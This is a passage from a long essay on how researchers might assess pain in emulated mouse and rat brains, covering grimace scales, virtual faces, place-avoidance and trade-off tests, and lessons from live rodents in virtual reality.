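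The mice may still have detected the acid but found it less unpleasant, by analogy with people who have pain asymbolia after insula damage. Mota-Rojas and colleagues cite the result to support using facial expressions to assess negative emotion. If the analogy holds, grimacing tracks the affective component of pain more closely than writhing does.

The evidence is thin, however. Only four mice had correctly placed lesions in the insula. Lesions in the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala did not change grimacing, although both regions are involved in the emotional side of pain. The insula might also help produce the expression itself, in which case the mice would have felt as bad as before while grimacing less. The result also does not answer Irvine's objection that grimacing is poor evidence of a capacity for pain.

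In an emulation, a researcher could silence the same part of the insula in a copy of the brain, restore it, and repeat the test as often as needed. If silencing it weakened the command to grimace but not the command to writhe, the emulation would reproduce the result in live mice. The researcher could then test whether silencing it also made the copy less likely to avoid a place where it had been hurt. If only the grimace changed, that part of the insula would more likely be involved in expressing pain than in making it unpleasant.

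### Other causes of a pained face

Sleep, grooming and illness change some of the features on the scale. Restraint raises scores, and anesthetics can too. The mice in Hohlbaum and colleagues' study were not in acute pain, and the anesthetics probably changed their faces. Hohlbaum and colleagues also say that the smell of a cat, aggression and contact with the whiskers affect a mouse's expression. Whittaker and colleagues found 11 studies of procedures that should have caused no pain or only momentary pain, and six of the studies reported raised scores. In one, the effects of picking mice up by the tail and tagging their ears often lasted a day.

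A blink can look like pain in a single photograph. This may be one reason why scores from photographs tend to be higher than scores given to the same mice live, although an observer's presence can also affect a mouse's face. Scores also differ between strains. Mota-Rojas and colleagues describe a study in which C3H/He mice scored higher than two other strains when none of the mice had undergone anything painful.

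Some of these causes are easier to rule out in an emulation, because the researcher can check whether the brain is in a sleeplike state and compare the face with the same emulation's face before the injury. But a virtual habitat can also add causes. For example, an accurate emulation will squint if the simulated light is too bright.

### Macaques

The rodent scales would not work on a macaque, which has no prominent whisker pads and can move its brows and lips much more than a mouse can. Researchers have adapted the Facial Action Coding System, a catalog of human facial movements, for use with macaques, and have developed a grimace scale for long-tailed macaques. Far fewer studies have tested facial scoring in macaques than in mice.

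Macaques also use their faces to communicate. They may bare their teeth to show submission or open their mouths to threaten, so a scorer has to know the social context. An emulated macaque in an empty virtual room would give fewer social signals, but isolation might cause distress that also showed in its face. Its facial movements could depend more on the forebrain than a mouse's do, since parts of a macaque's cortex connect directly to facial motor neurons. An emulation of the brainstem alone would lack that influence.

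### What a virtual face needs

The whole-body virtual mouse and the MIMIC-MJX rat have no facial muscles, so they cannot grimace. The table shows what each action unit would require.

| Action unit | Parts of the face | Source of the commands |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital tightening | Eyelids, with one muscle to close them and another to lift the upper lid | Facial motor nucleus for closing, oculomotor nucleus for lifting |
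| Nose bulge | Muscles under skin that can bulge and fold | Facial motor nucleus |
| Cheek bulge | Muscles that thicken as they shorten, under flexible skin | Facial motor nucleus, perhaps with the motor neurons of the jaw |
| Ear position | Ears that turn and tilt, with muscles at the base | Facial motor nucleus |
| Whisker change | Whiskers rooted in a movable pad, with muscles around the roots | Facial motor nucleus |

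Eyelids and ears could be fairly simple to model, since a few hinged parts might reproduce the relevant distances and angles. Whiskers are harder, but engineers have modeled a rat's whiskers and the muscles that move them, mainly to study touch. The bulges need soft tissue that changes shape as muscles contract, so a body made only of rigid bones cannot reproduce them.

A virtual face that models only the eyelids would probably be too limited for scoring pain, even though scorers agree on the eyelids most. *A model-specific simplification of the Mouse Grimace Scale* reports that scoring live mice on orbital tightening alone left a large amount of variation unexplained. Sleepiness and bright light are also especially likely to distort an eyelid score.

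Cheese3D is probably the best source of measurements for a fuller face. In *Cheese3D enables sensitive detection and analysis of whole-face movement in mice*, Daruwalla, Nozal Martin and colleagues (2026) filmed mice with six cameras at 100 frames per second. Software located 27 points on each face and calculated 17 features from them, including the height of each eye, the angle of each ear and the volume of the nose bulge. The system could follow very small movements as mice recovered from anesthesia and distinguish biting off food from chewing it.

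Cheese3D is better at detecting changes than at measuring some absolute sizes. Its measurements of eye opening typically differed from a 3D scanner's by 0.52 millimeters, against an average opening of 2.62 millimeters. For the nose bulge, the typical difference was 4.75 cubic millimeters, against an average of 7.74. Daruwalla and colleagues did not test Cheese3D on mice in pain. They also held the mice's heads still, and restraint alone can raise grimace scores. A face model based on such recordings might therefore have a slightly pained expression at rest.

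Films of a face do not show which muscles moved it. When a mouse chews, for example, its eyes bulge in time with its jaw, probably because the chewing muscles wrap around the base of the eye socket. A modeler who left out those muscles might attribute the movement to the eyelids. The modeler would need recordings of muscle activity as well as films.

If a modeler trained a virtual face on films of mice in pain, it might grimace in response to any unusual signal from the brain, just as a controller trained on lame mice might limp. It would be safer to train the face on films of mice blinking, sniffing and chewing, and to use films of mice in pain only to test it. If the model then reproduced the grimaces of the mice in pain from their muscle activity, the virtual face would be less likely to grimace without a command from the emulated brain.

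### Reading the facial motor nucleus

A researcher could also read the commands in the facial motor nucleus, the group of brainstem neurons that drives most facial muscles, without simulating a face. Daruwalla and colleagues note that the brainstem nuclei controlling the face are arranged in an orderly map, so a modeler could work out roughly which neurons serve the eyelids, ears and whiskers. This would avoid the errors of a virtual face, but it would not work for the mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku, because that simulation has no brainstem.

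Reading the motor commands could settle some questions that a photograph leaves open. A mouse can narrow its eyes by squeezing the lids together or by letting the upper lids droop. Neurons in the facial motor nucleus cause the squeeze, while the droop occurs when neurons in the oculomotor nucleus become less active. If the eyes would have narrowed only because the oculomotor neurons had become less active, sleepiness would be a better explanation than pain.

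The researcher would need to calibrate firing rates on live mice to convert them into grimace scores. Suppose the neurons that close the eyelids fire on average 10 times a second when scorers give the eyes 0, 20 times when they give 1, and 30 times when they give 2. A rate of 20 in an emulated mouse would then suggest a moderate squint. But if the emulation's neurons already fired at that rate before any injury, the rate would show only that the emulation was inaccurate at rest. The researcher would also have to separate brief bursts that cause blinks from the steadier firing that keeps the eyes narrowed, because an average could mix the two.

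Nobody has yet collected the data for such a calibration. Daruwalla and colleagues filmed the faces of awake mice while recording neurons, but the neurons were in the pontine reticular nucleus, not the facial motor nucleus. No single facial feature explained more than about 30 percent of the variation in any neuron's firing. Recording from facial muscles would be easier than recording from the motor nucleus, and it would be almost as informative because a motor neuron's spikes normally make its muscle fibers contract.

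The recordings would have to include mice at rest, asleep, restrained, and in pain with and without painkillers. The researcher could fit the relation between muscle activity and facial shape using some mice, then check whether it predicted the grimace scores of others. Without the sleeping and restrained mice, the calibration might make every narrowed eye count as a sign of pain.

Mice may suppress signs of pain when a predator or a person is near. If this happens before the command to grimace reaches the facial motor nucleus, reading the nucleus would not reveal the pain. Lacking a face could also alter the commands an emulated mouse sends, since it would not receive the sensations that a live mouse constantly gets from its whiskers and skin. Experimenters could estimate this effect by numbing the faces of live mice and measuring how much their facial muscle activity changed.

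## Place avoidance and motivational trade-offs

If a mouse stays out of a chamber where it was hurt, or crosses a hot floor only when there is enough food on the other side, its nervous system has to combine the noxious signal with a memory or another need. These choices are stronger evidence of pain than reflexes like squints and tail flicks, which don't require a decision. They also require more of an emulation, which has to learn, tell places apart, control its own movement and have something to gain.

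*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes to the Welfare* describes an experiment in which Appel and Elwood gave hermit crabs shells adapted to shock the abdomen, then slowly raised the voltage. Some crabs had shells of a species they like, and others had shells of a species they like less. The type of shell did not affect the voltage at which the crabs first flinched, but it did affect the voltage at which they abandoned the shell. Crabs in the preferred shells left at an average of 17.7 volts, and crabs in the less preferred shells left at 14.99 volts (Elwood 2025, *Changing priorities about protective shelters*). The flinch is a reflex and is evidence only that a crab detected the shock, whereas the choice to leave also depended on how much the crab preferred its shell.

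*Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* reports that shocks of 6 and 12 volts made shore crabs run about equally often, but only crabs that received 12 volts left their dark shelter for the light.

### Conditioned place avoidance

In a test of conditioned place avoidance, an animal learns to associate one of two chambers with something unpleasant. The test has four steps:

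1. Baseline: the animal moves freely between the chambers while the experimenter records how long it spends in each.
2. Pairing: the experimenter applies a noxious stimulus in one chamber, for example by injecting formalin into a hind paw. The animal also spends time in the other chamber without the stimulus.
3. Test: the animal moves freely again, with no new stimulus and no drug.
4. Score: the experimenter compares the time spent in the paired chamber before and after the pairing.

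No one applies the stimulus during the test, so an animal that leaves the paired chamber must be acting on memory. The score also avoids a problem that Deuis and colleagues describe in withdrawal tests, where the observer has to judge whether an animal moved its paw because of the stimulus or because it was about to walk or groom.

Avoidance can also distinguish between stimuli that produce the same reflex. *Chronic pain induces generalized enhancement of aversion* describes a short version of the test that uses a laser to heat a rat's hind paw, with ten minutes of baseline and ten of pairing. Rats withdrew the paw every time at both a low and a high noxious setting, so counting withdrawals could not distinguish the two, although the rats reacted faster to the stronger one.

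Johansen, Fields and Manning used place avoidance in rats in 2001 to separate the unpleasantness of pain from the immediate response to it. They destroyed neurons in the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex and then paired a chamber with formalin. The lesions abolished the avoidance, but the rats licked and flinched as usual.

In a similar experiment, reported in *Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture*, rats with sham lesions spent 304.9 seconds in the formalin chamber before pairing and 183.7 seconds afterward. Their avoidance score, the time before minus the time after, was 121.2 seconds. Rats with cingulate lesions went from 315.8 to 364.9 seconds, a score of −49.1. Among rats given harmless salt water instead of formalin, the time fell by about 27 seconds, which was not statistically significant. A 30-second fall in an emulated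 rat would therefore be little evidence of avoidance.

In *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness*, Juarez-Salinas, Braz and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in mice. They reversed the subtraction, so negative scores mean avoidance. Seven control mice scored −103.2 seconds and five mice with lesions scored +16.3. The lesions did not change how long mice licked the injected paw, how quickly they withdrew from heat or how sensitive they were to touch after a nerve injury. The groups were small, and the control mice had only a cut in the scalp, so the comparison doesn't control for the effects of an injection into the brain. But *Electroacupuncture inhibited carrageenan-induced pain aversion by activating GABAergic neurons in the ACC* reports the same pattern in mice with a different irritant and a different toxin, and its control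 mice received salt water instead of the toxin.

Cingulate lesions that stop animals from avoiding a place paired with formalin might make the formalin less unpleasant, or they might prevent the animals from learning where it happened. Fuchs, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing*, think a learning problem is unlikely, because memory problems usually follow interference with the rear part of the cingulate cortex. *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* cites an experiment in which cingulate lesions blocked avoidance of a place paired with formalin but not of one paired with electric shock. Animals with these lesions can apparently still learn to avoid a place. The result also means the region isn't necessary for every kind of pain-related avoidance.

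Johansen and Fields (2004), in *Glutamatergic activation of anterior cingulate cortex produces an aversive teaching signal*, found that exciting this region could itself drive avoidance learning. A lesion there might therefore remove the signal that teaches the animal to stay away while leaving the pain as bad as before. Evidence from people counts against this. Fuchs and colleagues cite a series in which 22 of 35 patients with cancer pain and 48 of 77 with other pain had significant relief after surgeons cut into the cingulate region.

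### Preference for relief

Place avoidance can miss constant pain because the animal feels it in both chambers. *Selective deficiencies in descending inhibitory modulation in neuropathic rats* gives a possible example. Researchers blocked the spinal receptors through which noradrenaline dampens nociceptive signals. Rats given sham surgery avoided the place where this happened, but rats with a nerve injury did not, perhaps because they already felt bad everywhere.

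Researchers can test for constant pain by pairing a chamber with pain relief. King, Porreca and colleagues introduced this test in 2009, in *Unmasking the tonic-aversive state in neuropathic pain*. They reasoned that a drug that healthy animals don't find rewarding should become rewarding to an animal whose pain it relieves. Rats with a nerve injury came to prefer the chamber where they had received pain-relieving spinal drugs, while uninjured rats showed no preference.

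*Spinal TRPA1 Contributes to the Mechanical Hypersensitivity Effect Induced by Netrin-1* describes a typical place-conditioning procedure. The two conditioning chambers differed in floor texture and wall pattern. Researchers first recorded each rat's location for 15 minutes and excluded any rat that spent more than 12 minutes in one conditioning chamber. On each of the next two days, the rats spent half an hour in one chamber after an injection of salt water. Four hours later, they spent half an hour in the other after a spinal injection of clonidine, a drug that activates noradrenaline receptors.

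King and Porreca describe a version with lidocaine, a local anesthetic, in *Contribution of afferent pathways to nerve injury-induced spontaneous pain and evoked hypersensitivity*. They injected it into the rostral ventromedial medulla, which can strengthen nociceptive signals in the dorsal horn. Nerve-injured rats came to prefer the chamber paired with lidocaine, but sham-operated rats did not. Injured rats also showed no preference if a toxin had earlier killed the spinal neurons that respond to substance P, which include many of the neurons that carry nociceptive signals to the brain. Each group had only six to eight rats, but the result suggests that the medulla's contribution to constant pain depends on signals rising from the spinal cord.

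An animal that shows no preference for a chamber paired with a painkiller may have no pain to relieve, or it may be unable to learn that the chamber is linked to relief. Juarez-Salinas and colleagues gave mice a chemotherapy drug that causes nerve pain, then transplanted cells that mature into inhibitory neurons into the front of the cingulate cortex. The mice no longer preferred a chamber paired with the painkiller gabapentin, although their paws remained sensitive. Mice whose transplanted cells had also spread into the rear of the cingulate cortex still preferred the chamber. This makes it less likely that the transplants simply stop mice from learning, but it doesn't explain why the wider spread cancels the benefit.

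In an emulation, a researcher could run this test without modeling a drug by silencing the nociceptive signals to the brain whenever the animal was in one chamber. An uninjured copy should not come to prefer that chamber. If it did, the silencing might be rewarding for some unrelated reason, or a fault in the emulation might be causing unintended pain. To distinguish these, the researcher could repeat the test while silencing an equal number of neurons that carry only light touch. If the animal came to prefer the chamber only when the nociceptive neurons were silenced, the researcher would have reason to look for a fault before doing anything else.

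### Pain against darkness, food and shelter

The place escape/avoidance test, developed in Fuchs's laboratory, measures whether a rat will leave a place it prefers to avoid having a sore paw prodded. Rats normally prefer the dark half of a two-part chamber. The experimenter injures or inflames one hind paw, then prods that paw whenever the rat is in the dark half and the healthy paw whenever it is in the light half. Control rats spend about 20 to 40 percent of the time in the light, and injured rats spend 60 to 100 percent.

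Rats with a nerve injury spent 60 to 65 percent of the time in the light before cingulate lesions and about 30 percent afterward, with no change in the force needed to make them withdraw the paw. Low doses of morphine also reduced the avoidance without changing the withdrawal threshold. Lesions in the hind-paw area of the somatosensory cortex made the paws less sensitive, but the rats still moved into the light. Avoidance and paw sensitivity can thus change independently, which would be hard to explain if avoidance only tracked the strength of the withdrawal reflex.

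However, activity in the cingulate cortex is not a simple measure of unpleasantness. Fuchs and colleagues found that electrically stimulating it also reduced avoidance, apparently by activating the pain-suppressing circuits of the periaqueductal gray.

Conflict tests put the noxious stimulus between the animal and its goal. In the mechanical version, a rat has to cross a floor of blunt spikes of adjustable height to get from a bright chamber to a dark one. *The Operant Plantar Thermal Assay* describes a version for mice with a reward in a painfully hot area. At 45 °C, spinal clonidine increased the time mice spent in the reward zone but did not change how far they walked, so the drug had not simply made them more active.

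Other devices heat or cool the face. In *The Effects of a Co-Application of Menthol and Capsaicin on Nociceptive Behaviors*, rats that had fasted for about 15 hours pressed their faces against metal plates to reach sweetened milk. The researchers first trained them with the plates at a neutral 33 °C and excluded any rat that took fewer than 2,000 licks in 20 minutes. Any rat that later refused a hot plate had therefore already shown that it knew how to get the milk and would work for it. An emulated rat should have to pass the same kind of check. In *Characterization of cold sensitivity and thermal preference using an operant orofacial assay*, seven rats had to choose between plates at −4 °C and 48 °C. They chose the hot plate more often, after switching sides six or seven times on average, so they had tried both.

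Rats will also go out into severe cold to eat. Swiergiel and Cabanac (1988), in *Influence de la richesse énergétique de l’aliment sur le comportement alimentaire*, gave seven rats a heated home at one end of a 16-meter zigzag maze and food at the other, in a room at −15 °C. The rats could feed for two hours a day, and the food changed every ten days. They ate the same weight of food whether it was ordinary, diluted with cellulose or enriched with fat, and they lost weight on the diluted food. The researchers think the rats were responding to how good the food tasted. Because the temperature never changed, the experiment can't show how much cold rats will tolerate for a better meal. The cold may also have been unpleasant without being painful.

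Hermit crabs take account of predators as well as the quality of their shells. Elwood describes an experiment in which shocks drove 95 percent of crabs from their shells in plain water and 80 percent in water that smelled of a harmless animal, but only 41 percent in water that smelled of a predator. Among crabs that left, the voltage at which they left was the same in all three groups, so a researcher who recorded only the voltage would have missed the trade-off.

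Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, offered bees two feeders of one color with 40 percent sugar solution and two alternatives of another color with 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the group. After the bees had fed from all four at room temperature, the researchers heated the first two feeders to 55 °C. When the alternatives were just as sweet, the share of visits to the heated feeders fell from 50 to 30 percent. When the alternatives were weaker, bees visited the heated feeders more often. This interaction between heat and sugar concentration was statistically significant, but not by much (p = 0.039). By the bees' last trip, landings without drinking had also fallen by more than half, which suggests that the bees were choosing by remembered color or position instead of testing each feeder.

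### The argument from a common scale

A mouse that accepts heat for a large drop of milk but not for a small one behaves as if it compares the heat and the milk on a single scale. Cabanac (1992) argues in *Pleasure the common currency* that this scale is pleasure and displeasure, and that animals settle conflicts between their needs by maximizing pleasure. If so, a trade-off involving a noxious stimulus is evidence that the stimulus feels bad, because the animal weighs the stimulus by how bad it feels.

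Some evidence from people fits this view. *A common neural scale for the subjective pleasantness of different primary rewards*, by Grabenhorst, D'Souza and colleagues, reports that activity in the ventral prefrontal cortex tracked the pleasantness of both a taste and warmth on the hand. But the study compared two pleasures rather than a pleasure and a pain, and a correlation in brain scans doesn't establish that people need the shared signal to choose.

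The argument is weak at two steps. First, trade-offs don't prove that there is a common scale, because two circuits that inhibit each other, one for approach and one for escape, would also produce more approach as the reward grew. Second, hunger could weaken the noxious signal before any comparison with food. Descending controls from the brain could do this in mammals, and Gibbons and colleagues cite research in which hunger made fruit flies respond less to noxious heat. A hungry animal may therefore accept the heat because it hurts less, not because the food is worth more.

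A researcher could test for a common scale by checking whether the animal's choices are consistent with each other. Suppose an emulated mouse accepts a certain heat half the time for 40 microliters of milk, and does the same for a certain bright light. If it weighs all options on one scale, it should choose the heat and the light about equally often when it has to pick one. If separate circuits handle each pair of options, there is no reason to expect this. Live mice would tire or learn over so many sessions, but a researcher could restore an emulated mouse to the same state before each one.

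Even a common scale need not involve feelings. *On the neural computation of utility* treats the value a rat assigns to a goal as an estimate of the goal's contribution to the rat's fitness, and a system could compute such an estimate without feeling anything. Very simple nervous systems can make trade-offs. The worm *C. elegans* will cross a barrier of copper, which it normally avoids, to reach an attractive smell, and a single pair of neurons helps regulate the decision. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* makes the similar point that changes in motivation could explain, without any emotion, why bees take more chances after an unexpected sip of sugar.

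Learned avoidance faces the same objection. According to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, cockroaches and honeybees learn to avoid places where they received shocks. In *No discrimination shock avoidance with sequential presentation of stimuli*, however, shore crabs entered the safe shelter no more often than the dangerous one. The paper acknowledges that sensitization, a simpler process than learning, may explain why the crabs left a shelter more readily after repeated shocks.

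Gibbons and Elwood describe trade-offs as consistent with pain, not as proof of it, and that seems right. The tests rule out explanations that rely only on a fixed reflex. Their results are stronger evidence of pain in a rat than in a worm because there are independent reasons to think that rats feel pain, and because the rat's avoidance depends on a brain region that affects how much pain bothers humans. For an emulated rat, doubts about functionalism apply to the first reason, but a researcher can test the second. If silencing the front of the cingulate cortex stopped the emulated rat from avoiding formalin but left its licking unchanged, the avoidance would at least depend on the same brain region as in the living animal.

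### What an emulation needs

Place avoidance requires synaptic plasticity, because the memory has to outlast the stimulus. A model with fixed synapses, such as Eon's fly, may briefly keep a trace of an event in its firing, but it can't form a lasting avoidance, so its failure to do so isn't evidence for or against pain. The plasticity also has to be in the right brain regions. *NMDA NR2A and NR2B receptors in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex* (2009) reports that NMDA receptors in that region, which trigger lasting changes in many synapses, contribute to rats' avoidance of a place paired with formalin. An emulation that could change its synapses only in the hippocampus might learn its way around a maze but not learn to avoid the chamber where it was hurt.

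A simple control is to pair one chamber with food. If the emulated mouse does not come to prefer that chamber, the researcher should not take its failure to avoid one paired with a painful stimulus as evidence that it feels no pain. Passing would be some evidence that the mouse can learn about places, but it might still be unable to learn to avoid them, since the formalin and shock experiments suggest that different kinds of place learning use different circuits.

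If an emulation's synapses are fixed, a researcher could still try a trade-off in which the animal senses both options directly, as a hermit crab does when it feels a shock inside its shell. A researcher could also copy a mouse that had already learned to avoid a chamber. The copy might avoid a virtual version of that chamber, but this would be evidence about what had happened to the original mouse, not about whether the copy had been in pain.

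The animal has to be able to tell the places apart. The chambers in the clonidine experiment differed in the feel of the floor and the look of the walls, and an emulation without touch sensors on its feet or a working visual system might not perceive either difference. Experiments with live rodents in virtual reality give some guidance on which cues are needed. The researcher should also run a second copy of the emulation with the chambers swapped, because a virtual body that drifts to the left would appear to avoid whatever was on the right.

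The emulated brain must control where the body goes. If a program moves the body along a recorded path, or a trained controller chooses the direction, the time spent in each chamber does not reflect the brain's choice. Crude control may be enough, since the animal only has to get from one side to the other. A virtual body that moves too clumsily for researchers to score guarding might still work here.

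Trade-offs with food or water also require working hunger or thirst. In a live mouse, hunger depends on signals from the gut, fat and blood that change as the animal eats. A brain-only emulation has no body to produce these signals, so the modeler has to supply them. If the signals match a full stomach, the emulated mouse will refuse to cross a hot floor for food and may seem to be in severe pain. If they match starvation and never change, it will cross every time and may seem to feel no pain. The place escape/avoidance test doesn't have this problem because it relies on a preference for darkness instead of hunger.

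A programmer could also build a trade-off by hand, giving a virtual mouse one number for hunger and another for pain and making it approach food whenever hunger is higher. If the numbers varied a little, the mouse's choices would form a smooth curve, but the curve would only reflect the programmer's rule. The test is informative about an emulation only if the weighing takes place in circuits copied from the animal and nobody adjusted those circuits to produce the expected curve.

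### A worked trade-off curve

In a hypothetical experiment, an emulated mouse can reach a drop of sweet milk by crossing a painfully hot floor. The researcher varies the size of the drop and counts how often the mouse crosses. If the emulation always does the same thing from the same starting state, the researcher has to vary that state slightly between trials. Otherwise, the mouse will either always cross or never cross for a given drop size.

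The probability of crossing for a reward of *r* microliters is

$$P(r) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-(r-h)/10}}$$

where *M* is the highest rate the mouse can reach and *h* is the reward at which it crosses at half that rate. With the hot floor alone, *M* is 100 percent and *h* is 40. An analgesic lowers *h* to 20. A motor deficit makes the mouse fall and give up on four out of ten attempts, whatever the reward, so *M* is 60 percent and *h* is still 40.

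| Milk (microliters) | Hot floor | Hot floor with analgesic | Hot floor with motor deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 27% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | 50% | 7% |
| 30 | 27% | 73% | 16% |
| 40 | 50% | 88% | 30% |
| 50 | 73% | 95% | 44% |
| 60 | 88% | 98% | 53% |
| 80 | 98% | 100% | 59% |

Without the drug, the mouse accepts the heat half the time for 40 microliters of milk. With the drug, it does so for 20, so the whole curve shifts left. The motor deficit lowers the curve instead. With the deficit, the mouse crosses half the time only at about 56 microliters, and a researcher who reported just that figure might conclude that the floor had become more painful. Testing large rewards prevents this mistake by showing that the curve levels off near 60 percent and still reaches half its maximum at 40 microliters.

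Some motor deficits are harder to recognize. If weak legs make walking tiring, the mouse may still cross every time for a large enough reward but require more milk to do so. The curve would then move to the right, just as it would if the pain got worse. To separate the two, the researcher can repeat the test on a floor at a comfortable temperature. Suppose a healthy mouse crosses the comfortable floor half the time for 5 microliters of milk and the hot floor for 40, a difference of 35. If weak legs raise these figures to 15 and 50, the difference is still 35. An analgesic should lower the healthy mouse's figure for the hot floor and leave the other at 5, whereas a drug that made the mouse hungrier would probably lower both. Subtracting the figures assumes that weak legs add the same amount to the milk required at every temperature, which the researcher could check by testing several temperatures.

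In an emulation, the researcher can also check the brain's outgoing motor commands on trials where the mouse did not reach the milk. If the brain kept sending commands to walk toward the milk while the body stumbled, the mouse had accepted the heat, and the trial should be counted as a crossing.

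## Lessons from live rodents in virtual reality

An emulated mouse in a choice test would have a simulated brain, body and surroundings. If it kept returning to a chamber where it had been hurt, a flaw in any of the three could be the cause. Experiments on live rodents in virtual reality help separate these possible causes, because only the surroundings are artificial. Live mice learn to fear virtual rooms and retreat from virtual predators, but some do not, and their responses depend heavily on the apparatus.

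### The apparatus

In a typical setup, an experimenter attaches a small metal plate to a mouse's skull and clamps the plate in place, leaving the legs free to run on a treadmill or a floating ball. Screens around the mouse, or tiny goggles in some newer systems, show a scene that moves as it runs. Researchers hold the head still mainly so they can record from the mouse's neurons under a microscope.

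The mouse sees itself moving, but its other senses don't confirm it. Its whiskers never brush the walls, no air flows over its fur, and every place smells the same. The vestibular organs in its inner ear, which sense acceleration and rotation, signal that the head is still. The mouse may also hear or smell the real laboratory, which doesn't match what it sees.

Head-fixed mice don't explore a virtual world spontaneously. Krishnan, Dong and colleagues (2025) had to train thirsty mice for 10 to 14 days to run along a two-meter virtual track for water (*A contextual fear conditioning paradigm in head-fixed mice exploring virtual reality*). Place avoidance tests depend on the animal exploring both chambers, so an emulated mouse that stands still in one of them hasn't shown a preference for it.

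An emulation has some advantages over a live mouse in virtual reality. It doesn't need its head clamped, and a programmer can calculate what its inner ear would sense as its virtual body turns. The MIMIC-MJX rat already has sensors for acceleration and rotation.

### Place cells in virtual rooms

An animal has to recognize a place to avoid it. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory for places, contains place cells. Each fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Virtual reality can disrupt this pattern. Chen, King and colleagues (2018) explain in *Spatial cell firing during virtual navigation of open arenas by head-restrained mice* that when the apparatus stops an animal from turning in a full circle, its cells can still track distance along a path but do not show the two-dimensional patterns seen in a real arena. Those patterns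 appear in virtual systems that let rats turn freely.

Chen and colleagues built a rotating head holder that let mice turn while running on a ball. They recorded 154 place cells in both a virtual square and a real one. The place fields were 1.44 times larger in the virtual square, and the cells' firing depended more on which way the mouse was facing. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced points across an arena, and these points were 1.42 times farther apart in the virtual square. Chen and colleagues suggest that the place cells became more sensitive to direction because the virtual square lacked local cues. They attribute the change in scale to a conflict between the moving scene and other cues, including those from the inner ear, which indicated that the mouse was staying in place.

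Larger place fields overlap more, so neighboring places may be harder to tell apart. The mice still learned, over two to three weeks, to find a reward at a fixed spot even after the beacon marking it had faded completely. *Multisensory Control of Multimodal Behavior* describes a similar result in rats, which used distant sights and sounds to find an unmarked reward zone with almost no vestibular cues. An emulated mouse with somewhat enlarged place fields might therefore still manage a place avoidance test, particularly if the two chambers were large and looked very different.

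In *Dynamic control of hippocampal spatial coding resolution by local visual cues*, Bourboulou, Marti and colleagues (2019) placed virtual objects along a route that mice travelled. Near the objects, more cells acted as place cells, and their place fields were smaller and more stable.

In *Entorhinal Neurons Exhibit Cue Locking in Rodent VR*, Casali, Shipley and colleagues (2019) ran mice along virtual tracks with evenly spaced, identical cues. Some cells fired at regular intervals, as grid cells do, but many of these turned out not to be grid cells when the mice explored a real arena. A researcher who used such a track to check an emulation's sense of place could mistake responses to the repeated cues for a working internal map.

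### Fear of a virtual room

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether mice would learn to fear a virtual room where they had received shocks. The mice wore a conductive sleeve on the tail. Before the experiment, each mouse had to keep running at least three laps a minute after the sleeve went on and again after the water reward stopped. Only about 40 percent of the mice met both requirements.

In one version, 27 mice explored their training room and then a new room, where they received four to twelve one-second shocks. They sped up immediately after each shock. The next day, they spent five minutes in each room without shocks. They were motionless for 23.5 percent of the time in the shock room and 17.5 percent in the training room. The difference was clearer in the time they took to finish their first lap, which averaged 41 seconds in the shock room and 15 in the training room. Some mice hesitated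 or moved backward.

The mice were also more familiar with one room than the other, although they had behaved similarly in both before the shocks. Krishnan and colleagues therefore ran two more versions of the experiment in which both rooms were new, and the mice again froze more in the room paired with shocks.

Individual mice varied a great deal. Of 12 mice that received six shocks at the same strength, seven froze more in the shock room, three froze more in the familiar room and two froze equally in both. An accurate emulation of a mouse chosen at random from such a group would have about a 42 percent chance of not freezing more in the shock room. A negative result from one emulated mouse would therefore be weak evidence that the shocks had not affected it.

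The fear also faded quickly. By the second day of testing, freezing in the shock room had returned to about its level before the shocks. In an emulation, a researcher could avoid this problem by restoring the brain before each test to its state just after the shocks.

Freezing is a risky measure for an emulation. Krishnan and colleagues' software counts any moment when the treadmill is stationary as freezing, so an emulated mouse whose controller had stalled would score 100 percent. The researcher would have to check that the mouse ran normally in the other room and that its brain had stopped sending commands to run.

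The mice also could not leave the room, because the program returned them to its start whenever they reached the end of the track. Freezing can indicate that a mouse remembers a room as dangerous, but testing place avoidance requires an arena the mouse can leave.

### The virtual burrow

In *A virtual burrow assay for head–fixed mice*, Fink, Axel and Schoonover (2019) gave mice a simple way to escape. The mouse stands with its head clamped and its body in a tube that slides back and forth almost without friction. It can pull the tube forward around itself, which is equivalent to backing into a burrow. A motor draws the tube away before each trial, and the trial begins once the mouse has stopped trying to pull it back. Every mouse used the tube without training, so the test avoids the heavy dropout of the treadmill experiment.

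The table shows how often mice retreated in response to different stimuli. The day before the smell tests, an experimenter gave the mice foot shocks in an ordinary chamber.

| Stimulus | Mice | Trials with a retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Strong puff of air on the nose | 5 | 100% |
| Dark disk expanding overhead, like an approaching predator | 3 | 73% |
| Dark disk shrinking overhead | 3 | 0% |
| Small disk sweeping across the screen | 3 | 13% |
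| Smell paired with shocks | 9 | 72% |
| Smell presented in the same chamber without shocks | 9 | 26% |
| Smell not presented in the chamber | 9 | 33% |

The groups were small, but the shrinking disk was a good control because it was as dark as the expanding disk and changed size just as fast. The mice were therefore not simply reacting to movement or darkness. The screen was the only artificial part of the threat, and the mice responded much as free mice do.

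Fink and colleagues aimed some puffs at the hindquarters to find out whether the mice were seeking shelter or just moving away from the air. The mice still backed into the tube, toward the source of the puff. Fink and colleagues then replaced the tube with a flat platform that slid in the same way. The typical movement with the tube was 14.9 millimeters after a puff to the nose and 17 after one to the hindquarters. With the platform, these distances fell to 0.2 and 2.3 millimeters.

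The mice on the platform had the same brains and received the same puffs, but they mostly just flinched because they had no shelter to enter. An emulated mouse in a bare virtual arena might likewise seem almost indifferent to a noxious stimulus that would make it flee if a burrow were nearby.

Harmless surprises can also make an animal retreat. An unfamiliar smell drove mice into the tube on 67 percent of the first three trials but only 10 percent of later ones. A researcher who tested an emulated mouse with a single burst of heat would also need to test it with something equally new but harmless, repeat both tests, and compare the responses.

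### From fear to pain

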